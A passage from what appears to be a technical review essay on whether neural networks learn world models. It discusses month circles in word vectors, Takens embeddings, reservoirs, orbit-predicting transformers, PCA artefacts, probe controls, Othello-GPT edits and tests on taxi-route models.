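where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The co-occurrence of two words now depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the symmetry that the earlier derivation assumed follows from the hidden variable. If g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, for example, K is a cosine wave of height 0.32. Two midwinter words then meet 32 per cent more often than chance, and a midwinter and a midsummer word 32 per cent less often. The eigenvalues behind the circle grow with the number of seasonal words, so with enough of them, blanking the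 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference.

One can read this result as showing that the circle reflects patterns in the text. Standard algebra produces it by condensing a large number of counts, and no step resembles the passing of a year. Some details of the other shapes fit this reading. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. In the sphere of stars, an object's distance from the centre depends mostly on whether it is a star or a constellation, and has no consistent relation to how far away it really is.

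On the opposite reading, the hidden variable is part of the world. People ski when there is snow, so they write about skiing in December and January. The counts have the symmetry of the year because the seasons shape what people write, and an algorithm that compresses the counts recovers each month's place in the year. This satisfies the core of Li and colleagues' definition, a simple match between the network's state and the state of whatever produced the data. Karkada and colleagues lean this way when they write that models evidently develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone. This reading implies that word2vec also has a crude model of the seasons.

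I think these readings are compatible, because "statistics" describes where the shape came from, while "world model" describes what it corresponds to and how the network uses it. A model trained only on text can learn about the world only through the statistics of text, so a statistical origin doesn't by itself rule out a world model.

However, a shape that comes from word statistics is weaker evidence of a world model. If almost any system that learns from co-occurrence will put the months in a circle, then finding the circle in a large language model barely raises the probability that the model contains anything more than word2vec does. Li and colleagues' "learned" condition is also harder to meet, because a linear function of fixed word vectors already recovers much of the map.

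### What a model does with the shape

A circle of months would be more than a by-product of word statistics if the model used it to reason about the calendar. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's states for the names of the months do lie in a circle, but that the model finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Berdnikov and Liokumovich, citing work by Engels and colleagues, instead describe language models as solving such problems by rotation, which here would mean going halfway round the circle.

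Feucht and colleagues took the part of a model's state that holds the result of a question about months, at layer 18 of 32, and copied it into a prompt with a plain sum such as "a+b=". In over 60 per cent of cases the model then output the predicted number, such as 14 for six months after August, or that number plus 100. It never output a month. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February". A circular representation of the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

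The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered 82 per cent of questions about intervals of up to a year correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. A method based on rotation should have no special difficulty there, because December and January are next to each other on the circle, like any other consecutive months.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model does use circles when it adds. These circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and the same 28 neurons use them for sums, months, weekdays and hours. So the model does compute with circular geometry, but it uses circles for arithmetic rather than the calendar circle. The study covers one model and only questions that involve adding. Another model, or a question about which of two months is closer to July, might still depend on the calendar circle.

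The sphere of stars has a similar problem. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich directly asked the models capable of step-by-step reasoning for coordinates, these models placed most of the stars and other single objects within 1 degree, far more accurately than the sphere would allow. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did this for over 70 per cent of the objects, although almost no sphere could be decoded from its states. Models can evidently locate stars without this geometry, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere is for. The sphere also nearly vanished from the eight leading components when the prompts concerned an object's age or brightness instead of its neighbours.

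Gurnee and Tegmark partly tested whether the model uses its map of places. They found individual neurons whose activity tracks location or date, and report that simple interventions on these neurons support the view that the model uses these features.

A stronger test would need a question that word associations can't answer. Suppose a prompt states that the invented town of Kalden is 100 km north of Lyon and the invented town of Verin is 100 km south of it, and a second prompt swaps the two names. Both prompts contain the same words, so averaged word vectors can't tell them apart. A model with a usable map should place Kalden north of Lyon after the first prompt and south of it after the second, and should answer that Kalden is closer to Paris than Verin only after the first. If moving the model's state for Kalden south on the map reversed that answer, the model would be using the map to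 reach an answer that co-occurrence counts couldn't provide, since the town is invented.

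## Can a network inherit the shape of a physical system's attractor from its data?

A series of measurements can contain the attractor of the physical system that produced it, just as word counts can contain the circle of months. The state of a network that reads the measurements may then trace the same attractor, even if the network has learned nothing about the physics.

### A circle from a sine wave

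Suppose a wheel turns once every eight steps, and we record only the height of a mark on its rim. The record is a sine wave. We can't locate the mark from a single value, because the height is 0.71 both on the way up and on the way down. We can if we also know the height two steps earlier, which was −0.71 if the mark is now rising and 0.71 if it is falling.

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
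|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height now | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Height two steps earlier | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

In each column the squares of the two heights add up to 1, apart from rounding. So if we plot one height against the other, the eight points lie on a circle, in the order the mark goes round. This happens without any learning, because two steps are a quarter of a turn, and plotting a sine wave against a copy of itself shifted by a quarter of a turn always gives a circle.

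Floris Takens proved a general version of this. Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, restate the theorem for a system whose states m form a smooth, bounded space of dimension q. A smooth and reversible rule φ takes each state to the next, and we measure a single quantity ω. For almost any smooth choice of ω, the list of 2q + 1 successive measurements

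(ω(m), ω(φ(m)), …, ω(φ²ᵠ(m)))

is an *embedding*, a smooth copy of the state space in which different states always give different lists. The copy may be stretched or bent, but a loop remains a loop. It also moves as the original does, so its attractors have the same dimensions, and small disturbances grow or shrink at the same rates. For the wheel, q is 1, so the theorem calls for three values, although two happen to be enough.

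The theorem requires that only finitely many states repeat within 2q steps, and it places a further condition on the eigenvalues at those states. Measuring the wheel only every fourth step breaks the first condition, because every position then recurs after two measurements. Each height is the negative of the one before, so the plot is a straight line, and adding more values cannot show whether the height is rising or falling.

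Li and colleagues use the theorem to illustrate why a world model means little unless the network learned it. They imagine a network that predicts the next measurement of a system with n variables, and a researcher who finds a smooth copy of the whole system in its activations. The copy is probably already present in any window of 2n + 1 measurements, so the network need not have learned it.

Takens's theorem doesn't make every such finding trivial, though. The copy in the raw window may be too distorted for a linear probe to read, and in that case a probe's success on the activations is still evidence of learning. For cases like this, Li and colleagues suggest passing the data through a random function and checking whether a probe does equally well on the result.

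### Random networks driven by a signal

Researchers already build random functions of this kind as recurrent networks called *reservoirs*, whose weights stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the readout, which converts the reservoir's state into a prediction.

Grigoryeva and colleagues analysed linear reservoirs, which follow the rule h′ = Ah + Cx. Here h is the state, x is the latest measurement, and A and C contain random numbers. If the spectral radius of A is below one, the starting state fades and only the measurements matter:

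h = Cxₜ + ACxₜ₋₁ + A²Cxₜ₋₂ + …

Takens's window is the special case in which A moves each stored number down one place. If A is random, it mixes the past measurements. Grigoryeva and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, a random reservoir with at least 2q + 1 units still gives an embedding with probability one.

Two units are enough for the wheel. The first follows h′ = 0.5h + x and the second follows h′ = 0.9h + x. When the sine wave drives them, both soon settle into sine waves with an amplitude of about 1.36, but the first lags behind the input by 0.6 steps and the second by 1.3. Plotted against each other, they form an ellipse. A weighted sum of the two can produce any sine wave with this period, so a linear readout could predict the next height perfectly. For more complicated systems, the next measurement is still a function of the reservoir's state, but computing it may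 require a nonlinear readout.

Some networks also inherit the fixed points of the system that drives them. *Generalised Synchronisations, Embeddings, and Approximations for Continuous Time Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2022) proves that random linear reservoirs running in continuous time almost surely embed these fixed points, and illustrates this with a fixed point of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with a butterfly-shaped attractor. Reservoirs are usually nonlinear, however. *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (2019) conjectures that nonlinear reservoirs also almost surely embed the driving system, but proves only that they do so with probability above zero.

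If random networks nearly always copy the attractor of the system that drives them, finding such a copy in a trained network is only weak evidence that the network has a world model. An unusually clean copy would be better evidence, as would one that a linear probe can read more easily than the copy in a random network of the same size.

Reservoirs copy the attractor because the signal keeps pushing them along it. A harder test is to replace the signal with the network's own predictions. A network that still traces the attractor must have learned how the system moves, at least on the attractor.

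### Right in one basin, wrong in the next

A law of motion also determines what happens elsewhere, including in the basins of other attractors. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, tested whether models that reproduce one attractor also reproduce the others. They used a version of the Duffing system that behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys.

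Three leading types of model, each trained in 50 separate runs on four trajectories from one basin, reproduced that basin but failed in the other. More data from the first basin didn't help, but data from both basins quickly did.

Suppose a learner is trained on the unit z′ = tanh(2z), but sees only paths that start above zero, all of which end at 0.96. The rule z′ = tanh(2|z|) fits those paths just as well. Under the true rule, a state of −0.1 ends at −0.96, but under the alternative it ends at +0.96. More positive paths wouldn't help the learner tell the rules apart, because both rules fit all of them. Göring and colleagues proved that, for flexible models and under broad conditions, infinitely many systems match the training basins perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount.

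A learner that knows the form of the law can find attractors that are missing from its data. If it knows that the rule is tanh(wz), it can calculate w = 2 from a single step from 0.1 to 0.197, and then use the rule to find the negative attractor. Göring and colleagues proved that one trajectory is usually enough for methods that build a law from a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and x³, to recover the law, provided the list includes the right terms. When the list lacked the cubic term of the Duffing equation, the recovered law was correct at best near the training data.

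Standard networks can represent both basins, since they learned both when trained on both. But training on only one basin can erase what a network has learned about the other. Göring and colleagues further trained 20 networks that had learned both basins, using data from only one. Error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while error in the trained basin stayed much the same. Networks also tend to have a single attractor before training. At the usual scale of random initial weights, every network they examined settled at one fixed point.

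A physicist who had seen only one valley couldn't deduce the other from the data either, so this weakness isn't specific to neural networks. But the physicist might know the form of the law from other problems, while a network that has copied an attractor may have no such knowledge.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its position predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

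An *inductive-bias probe* tested what else the transformer had learned. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The probe trains copies of the network on many small artificial tasks, in which the right answer depends only on the state of the supposed world, and examines how the copies generalise. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on this state would give similar answers for similar states. The transformer often did not, and it often gave similar answers for very different states.

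Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. These formulas are probably just fits to poor predictions, not laws that the network applies. But the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true state, so the task was feasible.

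The networks seem to generalise from what they needed to predict the next token. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on moves in the board game Othello, where different boards can allow the same legal moves. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. After further training to output the whole board, one network often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one.

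This need not conflict with the experiment by Shai and colleagues, whose transformer represented beliefs differently even when they gave the same next-token prediction. A network can hold a distinction that a probe can read without relying on that distinction when learning something new.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues prepared the data, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. Before training, the lists of numbers that represent neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's representations of the bins, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The representations captured coarse position but not the fine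 detail, and without accurate distances the network can't compute a force that depends on them.

In small transformers trained on sine waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the share of variation the probe missed by about 2.5, while doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. This may not fully explain the orbit result. The original transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have handled nearby bins consistently in some form, perhaps one that a linear probe can't read.

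Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that errors would build up less. They also varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With a long history, it predicted by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only the immediate past, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. An approximate form of Newton's law shows why the length of the history matters:

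rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM(Δt)² rₜ/‖rₜ‖³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is the time between observations, and GM is the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the last one adds gravity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next, but too few to determine an ellipse. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something like a force.

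Both solutions predict orbits, so we can't tell from good predictions which one a network has found. The ellipse is also a valid model of an orbit, though it is less useful for problems that involve forces. The history length the designer chooses evidently helps determine which solution the network learns. Finding forces in activations is also a different test from the one used by Vafa and colleagues, who looked at what a network does when it has to learn a new task.

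### Nudging a pendulum

We can also use a law to predict how a system would respond to a disturbance. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested this in a small study of TD-MPC2, a system that learns to control simulated bodies by predicting how its latent state will change. They trained 35 models to swing up a pendulum, with five random seeds for each of seven settings.

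They compared the models with a memoriser, which finds the most similar stored observation and replays what followed. A perfect match with the simulator scores 1, and a prediction that nothing will move scores 0. They then altered the models' latent states and compared the resulting change in the predicted path with the change in the simulator. If the predicted path didn't change at all, the relative error would be 1. The scores in the table are for the standard settings, and the last two columns cover all seven settings.

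| Steps ahead | Score of trained models | Score of best comparison | Settings with a significant lead | Relative error after a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 (memoriser) | 2 of 7 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 (memoriser) | 6 of 7 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 (no movement) | 0 of 7 | 1.73 to 2.27 |

At 10 steps, the models clearly beat the memoriser, but their response to a nudge was on average further from the simulator's than no response would have been. If a nudge should move the pendulum by 1 unit, no response gives an error of 1. An error of 1.6 could mean the model moved it by 2.6 units, or by 0.6 units in the wrong direction.

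The score mostly measures the shape of the path. It allows the two paths to proceed at different speeds, so a model can score well by tracing the right curve at the wrong speed. When Francisco and colleagues altered the simulator's physics, changing gravity by a factor of up to 2.7, the simulator still scored 0.59 at 10 steps, about the same as the trained models.

The biggest limitation is the map from latent states to observations, which was linear apart from an added constant. The researchers fitted this map on unusual states, in which the pendulum swung faster than random actions would normally make it. If TD-MPC2 represents the pendulum nonlinearly, the map would make even perfect latent dynamics look wrong. Any such error would affect only the models, because the memoriser works directly with observations. The map therefore can't explain why the models beat the memoriser, but it could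 explain much of the models' error after a nudge. However, the memoriser could search only a quarter of the stored experience, which may have made it easier to beat. The altered latent states may also be ones that the models never produce themselves. The study covered only one simple system, with five seeds per setting, so it offers little more than a reason to investigate further.

### Latent states that move like the system

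Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a way to test latent dynamics without a map back to observations. Let r(s) be the latent state that corresponds to the true state s, let f be the true dynamics, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics. A faithful model satisfies

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. In words, predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the world move on and encoding what happens. Different true states must also have different latent states, because a model that encoded everything as zero would otherwise pass.

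Another study tested TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWM on three simple simulated bodies, including a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could control the bodies well even when their latent predictions were poor. With images as input, predictions for the cart and pole went visibly wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Nonlinear probes could read positions accurately from the latent states, but velocities less accurately. These results support the doubts that the pendulum study raised about TD-MPC2, without relying on a linear map.

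But poor latent predictions don't prove that the learned dynamics are wrong. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combined exact dynamics with a noisy encoder, the errors grew over time and the predictions still failed the test.

In *world2vec* (2026), Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues report that better training can largely fix the problem. Their model learns the rate at which the latent state changes and is trained to predict up to 40 steps ahead instead of one. Its predictions one second ahead accounted for 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the latent states, compared with 37 to 51 per cent for similar models trained one step at a time, 15.5 per cent for TD-MPC2 and 52.3 per cent for DreamerV3. They also report that a version with readable equations accurately identified the dynamics of systems in a benchmark of 71 attractors.

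They were trained to do almost exactly what this measure tests, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for TD-MPC2. The test data also came from the same kind of random actions as the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the model would stay accurate in an unfamiliar basin. Accurate latent dynamics were also not enough for control. On the cart and pole, the model scored at most 232 points out of 1,000, while TD-MPC2 scored 894.

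### When the latent space is too small

Some latent spaces can't hold a complete copy of a system, however good the training. In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) worked out what an autoencoder can do with a limited number of latent dimensions. For example, one latent number isn't enough to encode the position of a wheel, even though that position is a point on a circle, which has one dimension. Any continuous encoder from a circle to a single number gives some pair of opposite points the same number. The decoder then produces the same output for both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

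The errors can be confined to a tiny region. An encoder's number could rise from 0 to 359 as the mark goes round, then drop back to 0 within the last degree. The decoder would be wrong only within that degree. Kvalheim and Sontag proved that a similar solution exists for any smooth, bounded space of states, provided that the latent space has as many dimensions as the state space. Training usually minimises the average error, which such a small gap may barely increase. But if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the data, the autoencoder makes errors in every region of the space.

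A model can still predict the wheel's position across the gap. After the encoder converts the starting position to a number, the latent dynamics can add 45 at each step, giving 0, 45, 90 and eventually 360, 405 and so on. The decoder treats 405 as 45 and 450 as 90. (The same method works for a torus but not for a sphere.) The latent number grows forever, so it has no cycle and no attractor. The circle exists only in the decoder, so a search of the latent dynamics for the wheel's attractor would find nothing, even though every prediction is correct.

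## Which tests separate a world model from the alternatives?

A network can predict a wheel's position without a circle in its latent dynamics, and a plot can show a loop even when nothing in the network follows a cycle. No single experiment can rule out every such case, so a claim about a world model has to survive several tests. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which needs only the recordings behind the claim.

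### Is the structure more than an artefact?

Researchers can't plot a thousand-dimensional state directly, so they usually reduce its dimensions with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plots normally show the first two or three components.

PCA can draw waves from data that contain none. Take a random walk, in which a point starts at zero and keeps taking random steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA makes of a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. At step t of n, the position on component k is proportional to

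cos(πkt/n),

and component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 for the second and 7 for the third, so a flat plot seems to capture most of what is going on. The first component goes through half a wave over the whole walk and the second through a full wave. Plotted against each other, they give a smooth U. The second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

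The cause is much the same as for the rippled curve of years. The typical distance between two positions in the walk depends only on how many steps separate them, and that is enough to produce waves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a random walk with an attractor, and PCA still gives waves. Before each random step, the point moves a fraction α of the way back towards zero, so zero is its only attractor. With many dimensions, the point never returns to zero but stays about 1/√(α(2−α)) step lengths away, or 2.3 step lengths for α = 0.1. Someone who saw a loop around an empty centre might infer a cycle, although the only attractor is the centre itself. However, a strong pull spreads the variance more evenly over the components, which is a clue to the attractor.

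In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named such patterns *phantom oscillations*. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that they arise from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. For example, if you subtract a bump of activity from a slightly later copy of itself, you get a dip followed by a peak, which looks like one cycle of a wave. Population geneticists mistook such waves in maps of human genetic variation for traces of ancient migrations.

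In phantom oscillations, each principal component usually has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, checked for this pattern after training networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors the networks learned for these numbers lay along a helix in the first three components. Kitouni and colleagues argue that the helix is real because a few components were enough to preserve most of the networks' accuracy, and because the helix was richer in structure than noise would produce.

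The accuracy argument is weak because a smooth artefact would also concentrate the variation in a few components, which could still carry useful information. The richness argument is better because even and odd proton numbers separated in the plot, and smoothness can't produce a difference between immediate neighbours. The effects of changing the helix are even better evidence. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the curves in the predictions.

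Independent evidence can also help show whether a pattern is meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports turning points in PCA plots of how transformers changed during training. Random walks have turning points too, so the paper treats the ones it found as meaningful only because they coincided with changes in the transformers' error on unfamiliar data.

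Without such corroboration, researchers can use *surrogate data*, artificial recordings that keep the simple features of the real ones but lack the structure in question. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used them to test whether brain activity really rotates. The surrogates had the same covariances across neurons, conditions and time as the real recordings, but lacked the interactions among these that rotation requires. The researchers ran their search for rotations on 1,000 surrogates. If, say, 12 of them scored as high as the real data, smoothness and correlation alone would produce such a score only about 1 per cent of the time.

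Surrogates exclude only the explanations built into them, and the result depends on the amount of data. In the motor cortex study, a significant result stopped being significant when the researchers used fewer neurons to match the small number of muscle recordings. So failing this test with a small sample doesn't show that the structure is absent. PCA can also miss structure. Dyer and Kording give the example of points along a single winding line shaped like a dinosaur, which PCA describes with the same two components as a featureless cloud.

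### Do the controls show the same thing?

A network's activations can contain real structure that training did not produce. Networks with random weights often settle at fixed points, and static word vectors contain rough maps. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurement on an untrained network of the same design and on the raw input.

The probe also needs a control, because the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes of the same design to predict these tags. No network could have learned the random tags from text, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random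 tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the large nonlinear probe could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. On parts of speech, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

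*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. Success on the control therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and low selectivity may mean only that the network encodes word identity well.

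Random labels are also less useful for maps. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, most test words had already appeared in training, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels. If a researcher gives cities random coordinates and tests the probe on new cities, every probe will fail, because the training coordinates don't help predict the new ones. Fixed word vectors are a more demanding control for maps.

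Comparing a probe of the network's state with a probe of the raw input can be unfair to either one. Suppose a game has 60 moves, each represented by 60 numbers, and the network's state has 500 numbers. For each property, a linear probe then has 3,600 weights to adjust when it reads the input, but only 500 when it reads the state. Li and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. It is one reason they use a random function as a control, since the function's output can be the same size as the network's state.

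These controls remove the architecture and the probe as explanations. They can't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

### Does the output follow when the state moves?

The best-known test of use concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million simulated games. It received only sequences of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, without the board or the rules, and learned to output a legal next move almost every time.

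*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an online essay, reviews the probing experiments on Othello-GPT. Li's team trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Nonlinear probes were about 98 per cent accurate, but a nonlinear probe might itself work out the board from a compressed record of the moves. Neel Nanda and collaborators then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player who had just moved, and linear probes reached 99.5 per cent accuracy.

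A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels. For example, let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player who has just moved and −1 if not, and let b be +1 if that player is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black when m and b are equal, either both +1 or both −1. Any weighted sum of m and b takes opposite values in these two cases, and also in the two white cases, so no cut-off can separate black from white. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour from m and b, although it can read m directly.

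Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Suppose a row contains my disc at C3, yours at D3 and an empty square at E3. I can play E3 because that traps D3. If a researcher changes the activations so that the probe classifies D3 as mine, the model should stop predicting E3 as a legal move, unless E3 traps discs in another direction. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to match such edits. The essayist, who had not been convinced by the nonlinear probes, tried with collaborators to disprove the linear result and failed.

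This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board to choose its moves, but it doesn't show how the network works out the board from the moves. Student researchers studied that question in 2024 and found many local rules. For example, one neuron's activity matched the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Another matched the rule that B4 is empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Individual rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board. The students conjectured that Othello-GPT combines many such rules and has no short general algorithm. Their report was a blog post that had not been peer-reviewed when the essay appeared.

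Whether these rules count against a world model depends on the definition. The board representation still qualifies under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple match between state and world but not an elegant way of computing it. The essay's standard is higher, since a model should also be abstract and easy to use for new questions. A collection of rules about particular squares would be little help on a 10 × 10 board, for example.

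An intervention also can't rule out shallow counting. Li and colleagues discuss a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing this neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. A neuron that only kept a running total of positive and negative words could have the same effect.

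Editing tests also depend on how researchers translate between world states and activations. To edit a board, a researcher must convert "the same position with D3 flipped" into new activations. If the conversion can be any function, it can look up activations that make the later layers output the desired moves. The edit would then succeed because the conversion contains the rules of Othello. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one of the paper's experiments, such mappings passed an intervention test perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Nanda's linear edits are less vulnerable to this problem, because a linear map has little capacity to store the rules. Testing the map on positions that weren't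 used to fit it reduces the risk further.

Negative results need care too. A transformer may write the same information at several layers, so Li and colleagues warn that an edit may have no effect unless it changes all of them. An edit can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself. Li and colleagues recommend testing such states, and the evidence is especially good if the output still changes as predicted. Nonsensical output, however, may show only that the state was unfamiliar.

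### Do different routes to the same place count as the same?

Board edits test a few states at a time. Another test is whether a model groups histories as the world does. Two histories that lead to the same world state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should differ in at least one. Van Rossem and Saxe found that their parity network merged states by exactly this criterion.

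Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the condition into measurements in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In a town with streets on a grid, going north and then east leads to the same crossing as going east and then north, so every route that is legal after one is legal after the other. The model "accepts" a route if it gives each turn a probability above some small threshold. *Compression* measures how often the model accepts the same routes after two different paths to the same crossing.

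*Distinction* measures how well the model tells apart two histories that end at different crossings. Both crossings may allow a turn north or east, but only one may allow north followed by west, so the difference appears only when two turns are considered together. Suppose ten shortest routes separate two crossings, and the model treats five routes as separating them, two of them correctly. Its distinction recall is then two out of ten, or 20 per cent, and its distinction precision is two out of five, or 40 per cent.

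Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. A model trained on shortest routes almost always produced legal turns, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations about nine times in ten. By these usual standards it had learned the map, but it passed the compression test for only about one pair of histories in ten. Its distinction precision was about a third and recall about a fifth. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the model's routes and found streets that don't exist, some of which ran across others in impossible ways.

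They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with another legal turn. Detours at about 1 per cent of turns cut the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two thirds. If journeys have 40 turns, about a third would include at least one detour at that rate, and the drop would mean that the model failed on almost every journey with a detour. Models trained on random walks through the city did much better on distinction and on detours, so the poor results come partly from the narrowness of the shortest-route data.

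Passing the test on long, varied histories would be good evidence that the network isn't relying on stored examples. With three choices at each of 40 turns, there are about 10¹⁹ possible histories, far too many to store. Passing would also rule out simple counting if the test includes pairs of histories with the same numbers of each turn but different end points.

A network trained on shortest routes learns which turns drivers take as well as which turns are legal. It may give a legal but pointless turn a probability just above the threshold after one history and just below it after another, and the compression measure would wrongly count this as confusion about the map. The test also requires the researcher to know all of the world's states and rules, which is possible for a street map or a board game but not for most of what people write about. Because the test uses only the network's outputs,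 a pass would not show that a particular circle or attractor was responsible.

### Does the model cope when the world changes?

A detour tests the model on an unusual route through the same city. A harder test changes the city itself, for example by closing a bridge or making a street one-way. A model with a usable map should be able to plan new routes given only this fact, while one that has learned typical routes may need examples of many new journeys. Models failed tests of this kind with unseen valleys, forces between planets and a nudged pendulum.

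A test that changes how the world works can be unfair if nothing in the data or the prompt reveals the change, because even a perfect model of the old world will fail. A fair test supplies the new fact and checks whether the network's predictions change for everything that depends on it. Passing can also be misleading, because a huge and varied training set may already include something very like the "new" world.

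Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

For example, suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent will press it ten times. Before starting, the agent must choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. The probability of more than six openings is 65 per cent, and the probability of more than seven is 38 per cent. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than" when k is 6 and "at most" when k is 7. An observer who sees it switch at seven out of ten can infer that the probability is near 0.7, and 100 presses would give a more precise estimate. The agent must be sensitive to the probability to choose well, even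 if it never states it.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for real systems. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent must observe the whole state and succeed at a guaranteed rate on all goals up to a certain length, including odd ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee a world model in agents that pursue only one-step goals. Nobody has shown that a current language model meets these conditions, and a good average score on a benchmark isn't enough, because the theorem requires competence on every such goal.

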